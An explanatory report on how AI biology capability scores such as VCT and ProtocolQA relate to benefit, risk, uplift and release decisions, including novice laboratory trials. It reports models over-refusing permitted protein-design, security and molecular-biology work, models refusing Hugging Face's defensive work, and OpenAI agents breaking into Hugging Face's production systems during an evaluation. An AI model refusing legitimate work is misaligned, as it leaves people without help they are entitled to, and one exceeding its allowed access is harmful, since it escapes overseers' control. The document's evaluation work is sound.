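# When one AI capability score counts as both a benefit and a hazard

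## What it means for one score to count both ways

Before a company releases an AI model, it usually runs capability evaluations, which test what the model can do rather than what its safeguards let users obtain. Safeguards limit harmful use through refusals trained into the model, monitoring, limits on access, and classifiers, which are separate programs that screen requests and answers and block some of them. Some evaluations measure a dual-use capability, a skill that is useful for legitimate work but could also help someone cause serious harm. Finding software flaws is one example, since it helps both defenders who patch the flaws and attackers who exploit them. Working out why a laboratory experiment failed is another.

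Suppose a scientist developing a vaccine and someone trying to make a weapon both have cell cultures that keep dying, and each describes the procedure to a model and asks what went wrong. A model that is good at finding the faulty step will be good at finding it for both of them. A test that measures the share of faults a model finds in failed procedures therefore predicts fairly well how useful its answer would be to either person. According to OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), the "same underlying capabilities" that drive progress in the field could also help people with minimal expertise recreate biological threats.

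Developers publish a model's test results in a system card, a report on its tests and safeguards that accompanies the release. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) lists laboratory troubleshooting under both beneficial capabilities and risk evaluations, and a higher score means higher capability in both. Many results come with an expert baseline, the score of human specialists on the same test. A raw percentage is hard to interpret without one. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an expert baseline of 21.1% on the text-only part of the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions. A model that scored 42% would get most of the questions wrong but still score about twice as high as the experts.

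### From a score to an outcome

Several things have to go a particular way before a good answer on a test turns into a cure or an attack. In the case of the failed cell cultures, the chain looks like this:

- Ability: the model can find the faulty step when it tries.
- Access: this user can get the answer out of the version on offer, with its safeguards in place.
- Intent: the user wants a vaccine, or a weapon.
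- Remaining obstacles: the user still needs materials, equipment, money, practised hands and time, and the would-be attacker also has to avoid notice.
- Outcome: the vaccine project gains a month, or someone gets hurt, or (probably the usual case) nothing much changes.

A capability evaluation is evidence about the first link, but people read four different quantities off the same score: the model's ability, the help available under safeguards, the uplift, and the expected harm or benefit. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use the term "evaluation gap" for the general problem that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk.

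### Ability

Even ability is hard to infer from a score. The score can be too high because the model saw the test questions in training, or too low because the testers failed to draw out what the model can do. Bengio and colleagues report that outside groups gave some models better supporting software and found greater cyber capabilities than pre-release tests had measured.

Refusals also make a score harder to interpret. Suppose a model faces 100 questions, refuses 40, and gets 45 of the other 60 right. Its plain score is 45%. Its refusal-corrected score, which counts only the questions it agreed to answer, is 75%. The corrected score is a better guide to the model's ability, while the plain score is closer to what a user of that version would get. But the refused questions may differ from the rest. If they are mostly the hard ones, 75% overstates the model's ability.

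*FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, gives a related warning about measures of how harmful a model's answers are. These measures cover only "the responses the model chose to give", so they can't be treated as measures of risk. *FUSE* reports knowledge, resistance to misuse and harm separately. They have different units, so adding them would be meaningless.

### Help available under safeguards

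Two models of similar ability can differ widely in what they will do for a user. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 141 protein-design prompts. The prompts came in sets of three that differed only in the biological target, which ranged from a harmless human protein to one from a regulated pathogen or a toxin. On identical prompts, the rate of outright refusal ran from 0.1% to 94.6%. Anthropic's models accounted for many of the highest rates. The paper attributes this more to the access path than to the model weights (the trained parameters), because 99.8% of those models' refusals had the same reason code, which suggests a few standard templates rather than case-by-case judgement. If so, the same weights might help users much more through a different interface.

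A false refusal occurs when a model or a classifier blocks a legitimate request. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on security tasks ranging from explaining a flaw to exploiting it. Five of the seven closed models refused every request the researchers classed as unsafe, but they also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe ones. The three open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, rarely refused anything. They succeeded on 62% to 68% of the safe requests and 59% to 64% of the unsafe ones. These success rates were the highest in the study, and they reflect willingness as well as skill.

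False refusals can hinder defenders. Saebo and colleagues recount that in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. When Hugging Face asked leading models to help it respond, they refused critical defensive work, and the company switched to open-weight models that it ran itself.

The refusal rate can't serve as the missing safety score either, because a weak model with lax rules and a strong model that fails to refuse some requests it should can both have a middling rate. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) compared 32 models and found almost no correlation between how often a model refused and the functional biosecurity risk of its output. The five models that refused more than 90% of requests did show low risk, but among the other 27, those that refused more were riskier on average. The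 proposed explanation is that models that refused part of the time were also more capable at biology than models that hardly refused, so what they did produce was more likely to work.

### Uplift

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with the model than with the other tools they have. It is a fact about people and models together, so no test of a model alone can measure it. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend at least three groups for an experiment: people with ordinary tools such as web search, the model by itself, and people with the model. They express the uplift as a ratio,

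U = (performance of people with the model) / (performance of people without it)

so that U = 1 means no improvement. The model-alone group shows whether people contributed anything or merely passed on its output.

Uplift (U) can differ widely between groups of users even when the model and its test score are the same. Suppose novices fix 20% of failed protocols unaided and 50% with a model, for a U of 2.5. If specialists fix 80% unaided and 88% with the same model, their U is 1.1. If nobody in the unaided group succeeds, U is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a flag that the model has made something newly possible. That seems right in a large experiment, but in a small one, a zero in the unaided group may just be bad luck.

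Anthropic's evidence on biology gets less clear as it moves from test scores to laboratory work. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (Anthropic, 2025) starts with a virology troubleshooting test, on which Claude models went from below the expert baseline to comfortably above it within a year. Anthropic then ran trials in which people had up to two days to write a plan for a hypothetical weapons project. Those with Claude, especially Claude Opus 4, scored much higher than those with only the internet. The Claude group used a version with its safeguards removed, so the result concerns what the model could add, not what a member of the public could get from it. A 2024 pilot in a real laboratory, with an earlier model, found no sign of uplift. It had eight participants and fairly basic protocols, on which the internet-only group also did well, so it is weak evidence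 either way.

### Expected harm and benefit

Even a large uplift does not establish most of the steps between a model's capability and actual harm. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cautions that a high result does not indicate that an attack plan could be carried out, that anyone attempted it, or that the tested model is available without safeguards.

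A crude estimate of the extra successful attacks in a year is the number of people who seriously try, times the share of them who get help past the safeguards, times the rise in their chance of success. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten people try and one in ten gets help. Two readers agree on the test score and agree that the help doubles a person's chance of success. The first reader puts the unaided chance at 1 in 100, which gives 10 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.01 extra attacks a year, or one a century. The second thinks the need for materials and hands-on skill holds the unaided chance down to 1 in 10,000, which gives one extra attack in ten thousand years. Their estimates differ by a factor of a hundred because they disagree about the remaining obstacles, which the test does not measure.

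They could as easily disagree about intent (how many people would try) or access. The benefit side has a similar sum, but with far more users, smaller gains per user, and false refusals as the main source of loss. Someone who runs a laboratory sees those gains every week, while a biosecurity official's job is to think about the rare case, so it's no surprise that they focus on different parts of the chain when they look at the same score.

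Researchers who try to estimate risk rigorously treat test scores as one weak input. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses them as "indirect evidence" for the parameters of a risk model. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) concludes that no single biology evaluation can be used to assess biological risk the way a simulated computer network is used to assess cyber risk. It describes the evidence on biological uplift as uneven and varying by stage of the process.

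Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what existing tools and rival models already make possible. A very capable model may add little if an equally capable one is already free to download. But that baseline shifts as new models come out, and Bengio and colleagues note that small increases can compound into a large one even if each is acceptable by itself. If ten releases in a row each raise the existing risk by a tenth, the risk ends up about 2.6 times as high as it started.

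### The drug-discovery demonstration of 2022

The best-known illustration predates the current language models. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina, had software that proposed new drug molecules and marked them down if it predicted they would be toxic. To prepare for a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons control, the company's researchers reversed that preference so that the software sought toxicity. According to their published account, reproduced in Ekins's *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, the software generated 40,000 molecules that met the target in less than six hours. These included known chemical warfare agents and new molecules with a higher predicted toxicity. "The thought had never previously struck us," the researchers wrote of misuse. Fabio Urbina, who worked on the project, told Scientific American in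 *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* that the run "wasn't any different from something we had done before".

Nobody made any of the molecules, as King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) points out, so the toxicity of the new ones remained a prediction. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design, sensibly locates the hazard in how easily someone could redirect the tool, which the exercise demonstrated whether or not any particular molecule would have been toxic. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) called the prospect of AI-designed chemical weapons an "unreasonable spectre", given how many such agents already exist. That argument is about marginal risk and is compatible with everything the company reported about the tool's ability.

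The researchers withheld details, and the journal's editor and reviewers cut more. Calls from the White House, the FBI and arms-control bodies followed. The researchers recommended, among other things, offering such models through a controlled online interface and sharing code and data only on request. Ekins later listed more engagement with dual use among the results of publishing, and in the same line asked whether it should have happened at all.

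### The release options

A developer with a worrying score has some choice about the links that come after ability. Many companies tie that choice to a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the company's own rules require stronger safeguards. The wording can be loose. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one threshold that turns on "material uplift" and finds no statement of how much uplift is material. The options themselves are these:

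- Open weights. Anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it. Outside researchers can study and adapt it freely.
- Public release with safeguards. Anyone can use the model, but it refuses some requests and classifiers may block others. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a release of this kind, for three models that the company treats as High capability in both biology and cybersecurity.
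- Trusted access. Only vetted users get a less restricted model or feature. The vetting stands in for knowledge of intent, which a model can't reliably infer from a question about dying cells.
- Delay. The developer holds the release back until it has better safeguards, or until defenders have had time to prepare.
- Withholding. The developer keeps the model, or some part or feature of it, out of users' hands.

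Companies can combine limits on public answers with fuller access for vetted users. In 2025 OpenAI planned to give the general public high-level answers on dual-use biology, without detailed laboratory troubleshooting, while it worked out how to give vetted institutions the most helpful version. Under that arrangement, a scientist asking why her cultures are dying would get a full answer if her institution had passed the checks. Otherwise she would get the same cautious reply as a would-be attacker.

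## Two laboratory troubleshooting tests: ProtocolQA and the Virology Capabilities Test

Researchers have measured how well models can explain failed experiments for two different reasons. In 2024 FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco, published ProtocolQA, a set of questions about faulty laboratory procedures, to learn whether models could be useful to biologists. In April 2025 SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics, and the Center for AI Safety published the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) because they worried that models might help someone misuse viruses. Each test's score is now relevant to both usefulness and risk. OpenAI reports ProtocolQA among its risk evaluations, and a good VCT score means a model can give the sort of advice a virologist would want from a senior colleague.

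Companies rely heavily on tests of this kind. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, by the research group Epoch AI, reviewed the companies' published model reports and found that automatically graded question sets made up around 40% of Anthropic's biorisk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's, with VCT among the three most common. These tests are attractive because their scores are easy to compare across companies and over time.

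### ProtocolQA

ProtocolQA is part of LAB-Bench, a set of tasks that also covers literature searches, reading figures, database lookups and handling DNA sequences. To make a question, someone plants an error in a working protocol (a written step-by-step procedure) and describes the bad result. The model has to find what to change. The original questions were multiple-choice, which *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) describes as a concession to easier grading. The test was very hard for models at first. By April 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had scored 78%, against an average of 79% for human experts, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary from people who worked on VCT.

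OpenAI rewrote 108 of the multiple-choice questions as short-answer questions, which the company considers harder and more realistic. The questions involve "egregious" errors in common published protocols. Nineteen scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience took this version, and their expert baseline is 54%. Every model in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) scored below that. According to figures that OpenAI published later with its biology model GPT-Rosalind-5.5, GPT-5.5 scored 37.3% and GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 36.4%. On a 108-question test, the two models differ by about one question, while GPT-5.5 trails the experts by about 18.

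Removing the multiple-choice options seems to have lowered models' scores more than experts'. GPT-5.5 is a year newer than o3 but scored about 40 points lower on the open-ended version than o3 did on the multiple-choice one. The expert baseline fell by only 25 points. This comparison is rough because the experts were different people and the two baselines may not be the same kind of average. Still, such a large drop in the models' scores is hard to explain unless the options had helped the models answer.

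LABBench2, the successor to LAB-Bench, includes 125 new protocol questions, called ProtocolQA2. Hired specialists wrote them from public protocols or from their own, some of which were unpublished. For each question, the writer had to plant an error, such as a changed incubation temperature, that would make the experiment fail unambiguously. The instructions limit the model to naming one important error, because models otherwise tend to suggest several changes. Some questions also require the model to find the error in a full PDF. Across the task types that the two benchmarks share, models scored 26 to 46 percentage points lower on LABBench2.

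Neither version involves running an experiment. Laurent and colleagues say that their tasks simplify hands-on laboratory work, ambiguous goals and repeated attempts over days or weeks, among other things. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), which introduces a rival test, cautions that the changes an expert thinks up for ProtocolQA2 may differ from the changes people make to protocols in practice. It is also given on the test that the written steps contain a mistake, whereas a scientist with a failed experiment doesn't know whether the cause is the protocol or something else, such as an old reagent.

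### TroubleshootingBench and unpublished protocols

If a model was trained on much of the internet, its training data probably included the correct version of a common published protocol. The model could then find the planted error by comparing each step with the memorized version. Success of this kind would be a poor guide to how the model handles a procedure that wasn't in its training data.

OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench to prevent this. Scientists with PhDs in virology, genetics, microbiology or protein engineering wrote down protocols they had personally used, including the equipment and reagents. If a protocol came from a publication, they had to change at least several steps significantly. They then wrote three questions for each protocol. Each question contains a subtle or realistic mistake in execution, such as poor homogenisation technique, and describes the failure that followed.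 After independent experts reviewed the questions, the set had 52 protocols and 156 questions.

Unpublished material also matters because much laboratory skill is tacit. People learn it at the bench or from colleagues and rarely write it down. Published protocols tend to leave it out, so a test based on them may miss the knowledge that a beginner most lacks.

Twelve PhD experts took TroubleshootingBench, and OpenAI uses the 80th-percentile expert score, 36.4%, as an "indicative threshold" for models. GPT-5.5 scored 44.1%. It did better on the unpublished protocols than on the published ones, which one would not expect if remembered protocols were raising the models' scores. The two sets may differ in difficulty for other reasons, though. Because the protocols are private, outsiders can't check whether the questions are fair or the answers right.

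### How SecureBio built VCT

VCT has 322 questions, of which 221 include an image. Each describes a situation in a virology laboratory and asks what went wrong or what to do next. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that the team recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate-level research experience (almost six years on average), many of them at a virology conference. Sixty-eight of them contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed and edited each question, and writers and reviewers did not know each other's identities. SecureBio removed any question that non-experts could answer by searching the web.

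The test mainly covers virology methods with dual-use potential and closely related methods. SecureBio left out general molecular and cell biology. It also left out a small amount of virology that it judged too hazardous, so a VCT score is only indirect evidence of how well a model handles the most dangerous material.

The model usually has to select all the correct statements from a list, though questions can also be open-ended. As a baseline, SecureBio gave expert virologists questions in the areas where they said they were strongest, and they averaged 22.1%. The o3 model scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions they had answered. The first model to beat the median expert was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, over a year before SecureBio published the test.

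### VCT scores from 2024 to 2026

Scores have kept rising. The figures below come from SecureBio, including its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* and *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). The one exception is the score for Claude Opus 4.5, which comes from TakeoverBench's public tracker, *Biological weapons development*.

| Model | Released | VCT score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new version) | October 2024 | 33.6% |
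| o3 | April 2025 | 43.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 (pre-release version) | April 2026 | 52.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | about 54% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | about 61% |

GPT-5.5 outscored every expert who had taken the test. SecureBio had seen only one other model do that, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert baseline has barely changed and is 21.6% in SecureBio's most recent chart.

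GPT-6.2 Astra's 61% is a refusal-corrected score that SecureBio obtained from an early version with OpenAI's biology classifiers switched off, so members of the public might get less help from the released version. The correction makes no difference if a model refuses nothing, as with GPT-5.5 on VCT, but it can make a large difference on related tests. On SecureBio's test about human pathogens of especially high concern, GPT-5.5 scored 64.7%. Only GPT-5.4, which refused 35% of the questions, and Claude Opus 4, which refused over 90%, had higher corrected scores. Claude Opus 4's score therefore rests on a small and possibly unrepresentative set of questions. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), which describes a SecureBio test of practical computer tasks in biology, marks a result as low-confidence if the model refused at least half of the attempts.

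GPT-6.2 Astra's other results were mixed. It scored far above the median expert on all of SecureBio's knowledge tests. Compared with the earlier GPT-6 Astra, it gained about three points on VCT and a little on the high-concern pathogens, but it did worse on routine molecular biology and on a test of very specialised knowledge. SecureBio also tested a variant without biological safeguards. This variant scored between 77.9% and 106.6% on rebuilding published biological AI tools from the papers describing them, where a score above 100% means it beat the published result. It scored 69.8% on a test of evading the screening of DNA orders, slightly below GPT-6 Astra's 72.8%. SecureBio judged overall that GPT-6.2 Astra was not a distinct step change in biological capability.

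The screening test also revealed a gap in the safeguards. With the classifiers off, the early version refused only 2.1% of the requests, whereas previous pre-release models had refused them all. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request. The versions with full production safeguards refused every request throughout.

### Why the experts score so low

The baseline of 22.1% means that people with years of research experience got nearly four out of five questions wrong in their own specialities.

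Much of this may be down to the scoring. Take a question with five statements, and an expert who judges each statement correctly 74% of the time. If the judgements are independent, the chance of getting all five right is 0.74⁵, or about 22%. On the same assumptions, o3's 43.8% corresponds to about 85% accuracy per statement, and GPT-6.2 Astra's 61% to about 91%. So a model that scores nearly three times as high as the experts might be right about a single statement 91% of the time where they are right 74% of the time. That is still a clear lead. (Real questions vary in length and the judgements aren't independent, so these figures are only illustrative.)

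SecureBio has another explanation. The answer key records what a few virologists agreed on, and individual virologists were worse than expected at identifying that consensus. Models were surprisingly good at it, presumably because they learned from the writings of the whole field. But experts in real laboratories don't work alone. The SecureBio virologist who wrote the account recalls showing pictures of cells and gels to several colleagues during a PhD before deciding what to do. The baseline excludes this kind of consultation, so it probably understates what a well-connected virologist can do and better reflects the ability of one working alone.

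The answer key may also contain mistakes. SecureBio noticed a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the key. Such mistakes hardly matter when the best model scores 44%, but they matter more as scores rise, because an answer better than the experts' own would be marked wrong.

Low expert scores are common on narrow tests. In ABC-Bench, biologists had up to five hours for each of three tasks that required both molecular biology and programming. Their average scores ranged from 0.20 to 0.33 out of 1, and every model tested beat the median expert. The experts made errors in both the biology and the code. Liu and colleagues argue that precisely specified human baselines are critical for judging what a new model adds. Their own baselines came from 9 to 13 people per task, so replacing one or two of them could have changed the baselines noticeably.

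### Above the experts on one test, below them on another

GPT-5.5 scored about two-thirds of the expert baseline on open-ended ProtocolQA. It scored about 2.4 times the baseline on 350 virology questions that SecureBio supplied to OpenAI. The table also includes two other troubleshooting tests, including one on tacit knowledge that OpenAI created with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. All the figures come from OpenAI.

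| Test | Format | Expert baseline | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | Short written answer | 54% (consensus) | 37.3% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Multiple-choice | 80% (consensus) | 78.3% |
| TroubleshootingBench | Short written answer | 36.4% (80th percentile) | 44.1% |
| SecureBio virology questions | Select all correct statements | 22.1% (median) | 53.7% |

OpenAI describes the two baselines that GPT-5.5 missed as consensus baselines, while the two it beat come from the scores of individual experts. A consensus is usually harder to beat because pooling several people's answers cancels out some of their individual mistakes. If SecureBio is right that models do well on VCT because they have absorbed the views of a whole field, then comparing a model with one virologist is somewhat like comparing a group's pooled answers with one member's.

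This probably accounts for some of the contrast between ProtocolQA and VCT, though the tests differ in other ways too. ProtocolQA uses common protocols that are familiar to anyone who has worked in a laboratory, whereas VCT's writers drew on niche problems that they had got wrong themselves. ProtocolQA also requires a written diagnosis. Four tests aren't enough to separate these effects, but they do show that one model can be both "below expert level" on ProtocolQA and "above expert level" on VCT. Interpreting either phrase requires knowing who the experts were and whether they answered alone.

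### Shortcuts and VCT-v2

Answer choices can help someone who knows very little. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) includes comments from volunteers who answered questions from VCT and a related test. One volunteer, who had no model and no background in virology, used the answer choices to narrow down the possibilities and compared the process to solving logic puzzles. Another asked a model for facts that would eliminate some of the choices. A model taking the test alone could use similar methods.

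SecureBio has since updated the test and describes the new version, VCT-v2, as more shortcut-resistant. Blind guessing is a lesser worry than ruling statements out by logic, which could work much better. Someone who flipped a coin for each of five statements would get them all right only one time in 32.

GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on both versions. Its score would probably have fallen on the new version if shortcuts had contributed much to the original result, so this is decent evidence that the score reflects knowledge of the material. The new questions could be easier in some other way that offsets the loss of shortcuts, but that would be quite a coincidence. The model might still do worse without statements to choose from. The fall in scores on ProtocolQA suggests that recognising a correct diagnosis is a good deal easier than producing one, which is what a person with a failed experiment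 needs help with.

### The expert baseline as a cut-off for concern

A model may become dangerous before it reaches the expert baseline. The threshold for TroubleshootingBench is the 80th-percentile score, so roughly four-fifths of the PhD scientists who took the test fell below it, and some of them could presumably do serious harm if they wanted to. AI Frontiers makes this objection to companies in general, saying that their thresholds are becoming so high that real virologists might count as "not concerning enough". The objection seems right, because an adviser can be less skilled than the best specialists and still get a stuck novice past the next obstacle.

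A model can also beat the experts on a test without posing much additional danger. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 got the highest VCT score SecureBio had recorded. Before the model's release, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested its ability to give biology experts technical help in hypothetical scenarios relevant to national security. OpenAI reports that the testing did not indicate a broad increase in such capabilities over a version of the older GPT-5 without refusals. SecureBio concluded that the model's potential to help experts with sophisticated planning "remains a critical biosecurity consideration". The two findings are compatible because the center compared the model with an earlier one, while SecureBio judged its absolute level of capability.

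Some of OpenAI's cut-offs don't depend on experts. For general biochemistry, it decided in advance that a 30% jump over the previous model would call for further investigation, and GPT-5.5 gained 1.35 percentage points. For the task of predicting which designed proteins will bind to a target, it set the level of concern at 50% correct, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%. It reasoned that errors compound across the many steps of biological work, so one unreliable step can make a whole project fail. This second cut-off is at least based on an argument about when a skill would start to matter in practice, although the choice of 50% is still a hypothesis.

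OpenAI did not rely on any single baseline in deciding how to treat GPT-5.5. It treated the model as having High capability in biology, the level at which its rules require stronger safeguards, even though the model scored well below the experts on ProtocolQA.

### Is expert troubleshooting itself dual-use?

SecureBio grants that VCT does not measure how hazardous a model is. Laboratories use every technique in the test daily for beneficial research. But SecureBio argues that the same help works just as well for methods that would be especially worrying in the wrong hands. It therefore wants developers to treat the ability to give expert assistance as dual-use in itself, with extra oversight but with access for legitimate researchers and institutions. It also proposes that public models should not give expert guidance on the methods most conducive to mass harm, such as detailed protocols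 for culturing organisms at biosafety levels 3 and 4, the two strictest levels of laboratory containment.

Later results fit the claim that the skill carries over. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 scored 56.2% on routine molecular biology, 52.0% on VCT and 64.7% on pathogens of especially high concern. The tests may differ in difficulty, but there is no sign that the model's ability is limited to the safer subjects.

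An AI Frontiers article goes further, estimating that there are a few hundred virologists from top programmes and arguing that models could give their skills to hundreds of millions of people, which would raise the risk of a deliberate release by orders of magnitude. That claim goes well beyond what VCT can support, because it treats anyone who can get a good answer as having a virologist's skills. The article accepts that no freely available model at the time could create and release a lethal virus for a user with no expertise. Its main proposal, filters by default and trusted access for researchers, doesn't depend on the larger claim.

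One objection to SecureBio's argument is that only someone who already knows a lot of virology could ask such detailed questions. SecureBio accepts that this is partly true, but answers that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can take a beginner to the point where they would normally need an expert. It says VCT covers the problems on which virologists expect people to get stuck at that point. Trials with people would have to test whether beginners get that far.

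Another reply is that VCT captures too little of what troubleshooting involves. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk about SecureBio's own work, Cai calls the test "pretty limited" because it covers only a single question and answer. In a laboratory, the first suggestion often fails and the scientist comes back with new results. It isn't obvious which way this biases the score. A longer conversation would give the model a chance to correct itself, but it would also give a beginner more chances to describe the problem badly or do the next step wrong. In *SecureBio AI*, Mueller and Donoughe (2026) say that a central aim of the team's work in 2025 was to look beyond whether a model knows biology to whether it meaningfully expands harmful capabilities.

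Cai describes many biology evaluations as close to saturated, meaning that models already score about as high as the tests can measure, and wants new ones that aren't tied to human expert performance. SecureBio now publishes its scores on a dashboard, partly to detect when a test saturates. A score of about 61% probably still leaves room for improvement on VCT, though disputed answers in the key would put the highest achievable score below 100%.

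After finishing the test, SecureBio asked some of the participating virologists whether a model that matched them on such problems would help in the laboratory. Almost all expected large gains in productivity, although none was using a language model for work at the time. Restricting all help with laboratory troubleshooting would deprive ordinary research of those gains. Claude Opus 4, for example, refused more than half of the questions on SecureBio's test of routine molecular biology, which covers techniques such as western blotting, a standard way to detect proteins. SecureBio's proposal is much narrower. It restricts certain methods and organisms, and would presumably leave most of what ProtocolQA covers open to everyone. A developer would still need safeguards that can distinguish restricted topics from permitted ones, and SecureBio has since built a separate test, BioTIER, to check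 whether they do.

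## Laboratory trials: do high scores change what people can do?

By mid-2025 the best models were beating most virologists on VCT's questions, but it was still unclear whether a beginner with such a model would get any further at a laboratory bench. Two American research teams recruited beginners to find out. OpenAI and its partners ran different experiments, in which a model proposed designs or procedures and skilled people or robots carried them out. People usually cite the trials with beginners when arguing about danger and OpenAI's experiments when arguing about benefit.

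### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial so far. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models plus the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory between late June and late August 2025.

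The five tasks were pipetting accurately, keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring the amount of RNA in a sample. The main measure of success was completing all of the middle three, which represent the core of the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and they had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked.

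The model group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Before the random assignment, everyone took a four-hour course on using such models. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Four people in the model group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The table gives the difference between the two success rates and their ratio. The ratio has a 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true ratios that fit the data.

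| Task | Difference (model group minus internet group) | Ratio | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | −1.4 points | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Pipetting | +4.2 points | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| Cell culture | +13.6 points | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| DNA assembly | −2.8 points | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Virus production | +6.3 points | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| RNA measurement | +3.8 points | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |

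None of these differences was statistically significant. Cell culture came closest, with 68.8% of the model group succeeding against 55.3% of the internet group (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was wider and significant, at 79.7% against 62.5% (P = 0.025). But the researchers did not adjust for testing several tasks, so this is weaker evidence than a P-value of 0.025 would usually be.

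Some of the other measures also favoured the models. The model group succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the model group reached each step except the final one of DNA assembly. Pooling all five tasks, they estimated that a model makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. The upper end matches that of the main result by coincidence. They added this analysis because few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had registered in advance.

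Participants with models sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. For DNA assembly, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended wrong reagents. The model group made its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but did not get them right any sooner. During the trial, people with models came to think the models helped them less, while people without models became more convinced that models would have helped.

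### What "no significant difference" leaves open

The main result depends on nine people, and the two groups differ by one person. The P-value of 0.759 means that if the models had no effect, a result at least this favourable to the model group would occur about three times in four. It does not mean there is a 76% chance that the models had no effect.

The interval, which runs from a ratio of 0.24 to 2.62, is more informative. If the true success rate without a model is 6.6%, the rate with a model would be 1.6% at the low end and about 17% at the high end. The data are therefore consistent both with a model that prevents three-quarters of the beginners who would otherwise have succeeded from doing so and with one that more than doubles the number who succeed.

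The trial does rule out the large effect its designers had planned for. They had assumed 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would finish, a gap of 21.6 percentage points. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%, a gap of 15 points. The interval for the actual difference runs from −9.9 to +6.9 points, which excludes both gaps. In relative terms, however, both predictions amount to slightly more than a doubling, and a doubling is well inside the interval for the ratio.

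Whether the difference in percentage points or the ratio matters more depends on the use. A college that wants more of its students to finish a practical course can conclude from the difference that these models wouldn't have transformed its results. An attack is a much harder project, with a much lower unaided chance of success, perhaps 1 in 10,000. A limit of seven percentage points is too large to be useful for such a small chance, so someone estimating the risk of an attack would have to use the trial's ratio, which is very uncertain.

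The trial had too few completions to measure the models' effect on success precisely. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial with these completion rates would detect a true doubling of the odds of success only 36% of the time, and a tripling 73% of the time. Taken together, the measures suggest that mid-2025 models gave beginners a modest advantage on parts of the work, but their effect on finishing all of it remains very uncertain.

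### A pilot with ten novices at Los Alamos

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a much smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to get bacteria to take up a supplied piece of DNA and produce proinsulin, the precursor of insulin. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet. The task took three days, and each person could make two attempts.

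On the first attempt, three people with the model finished and one without it did, so the ratio of success rates was 3. After two attempts the counts were four and three, which lowered the ratio to about 1.3. Laboratory analysis confirmed proinsulin in samples from three people with the model and two without, a ratio of 1.5. With groups this small, chance alone would produce a lead of three to one or better about a quarter of the time, and a lead of four to three or better about half the time. The researchers call the results "consistent with skills-based uplift" but accept that the study was too small to establish it.

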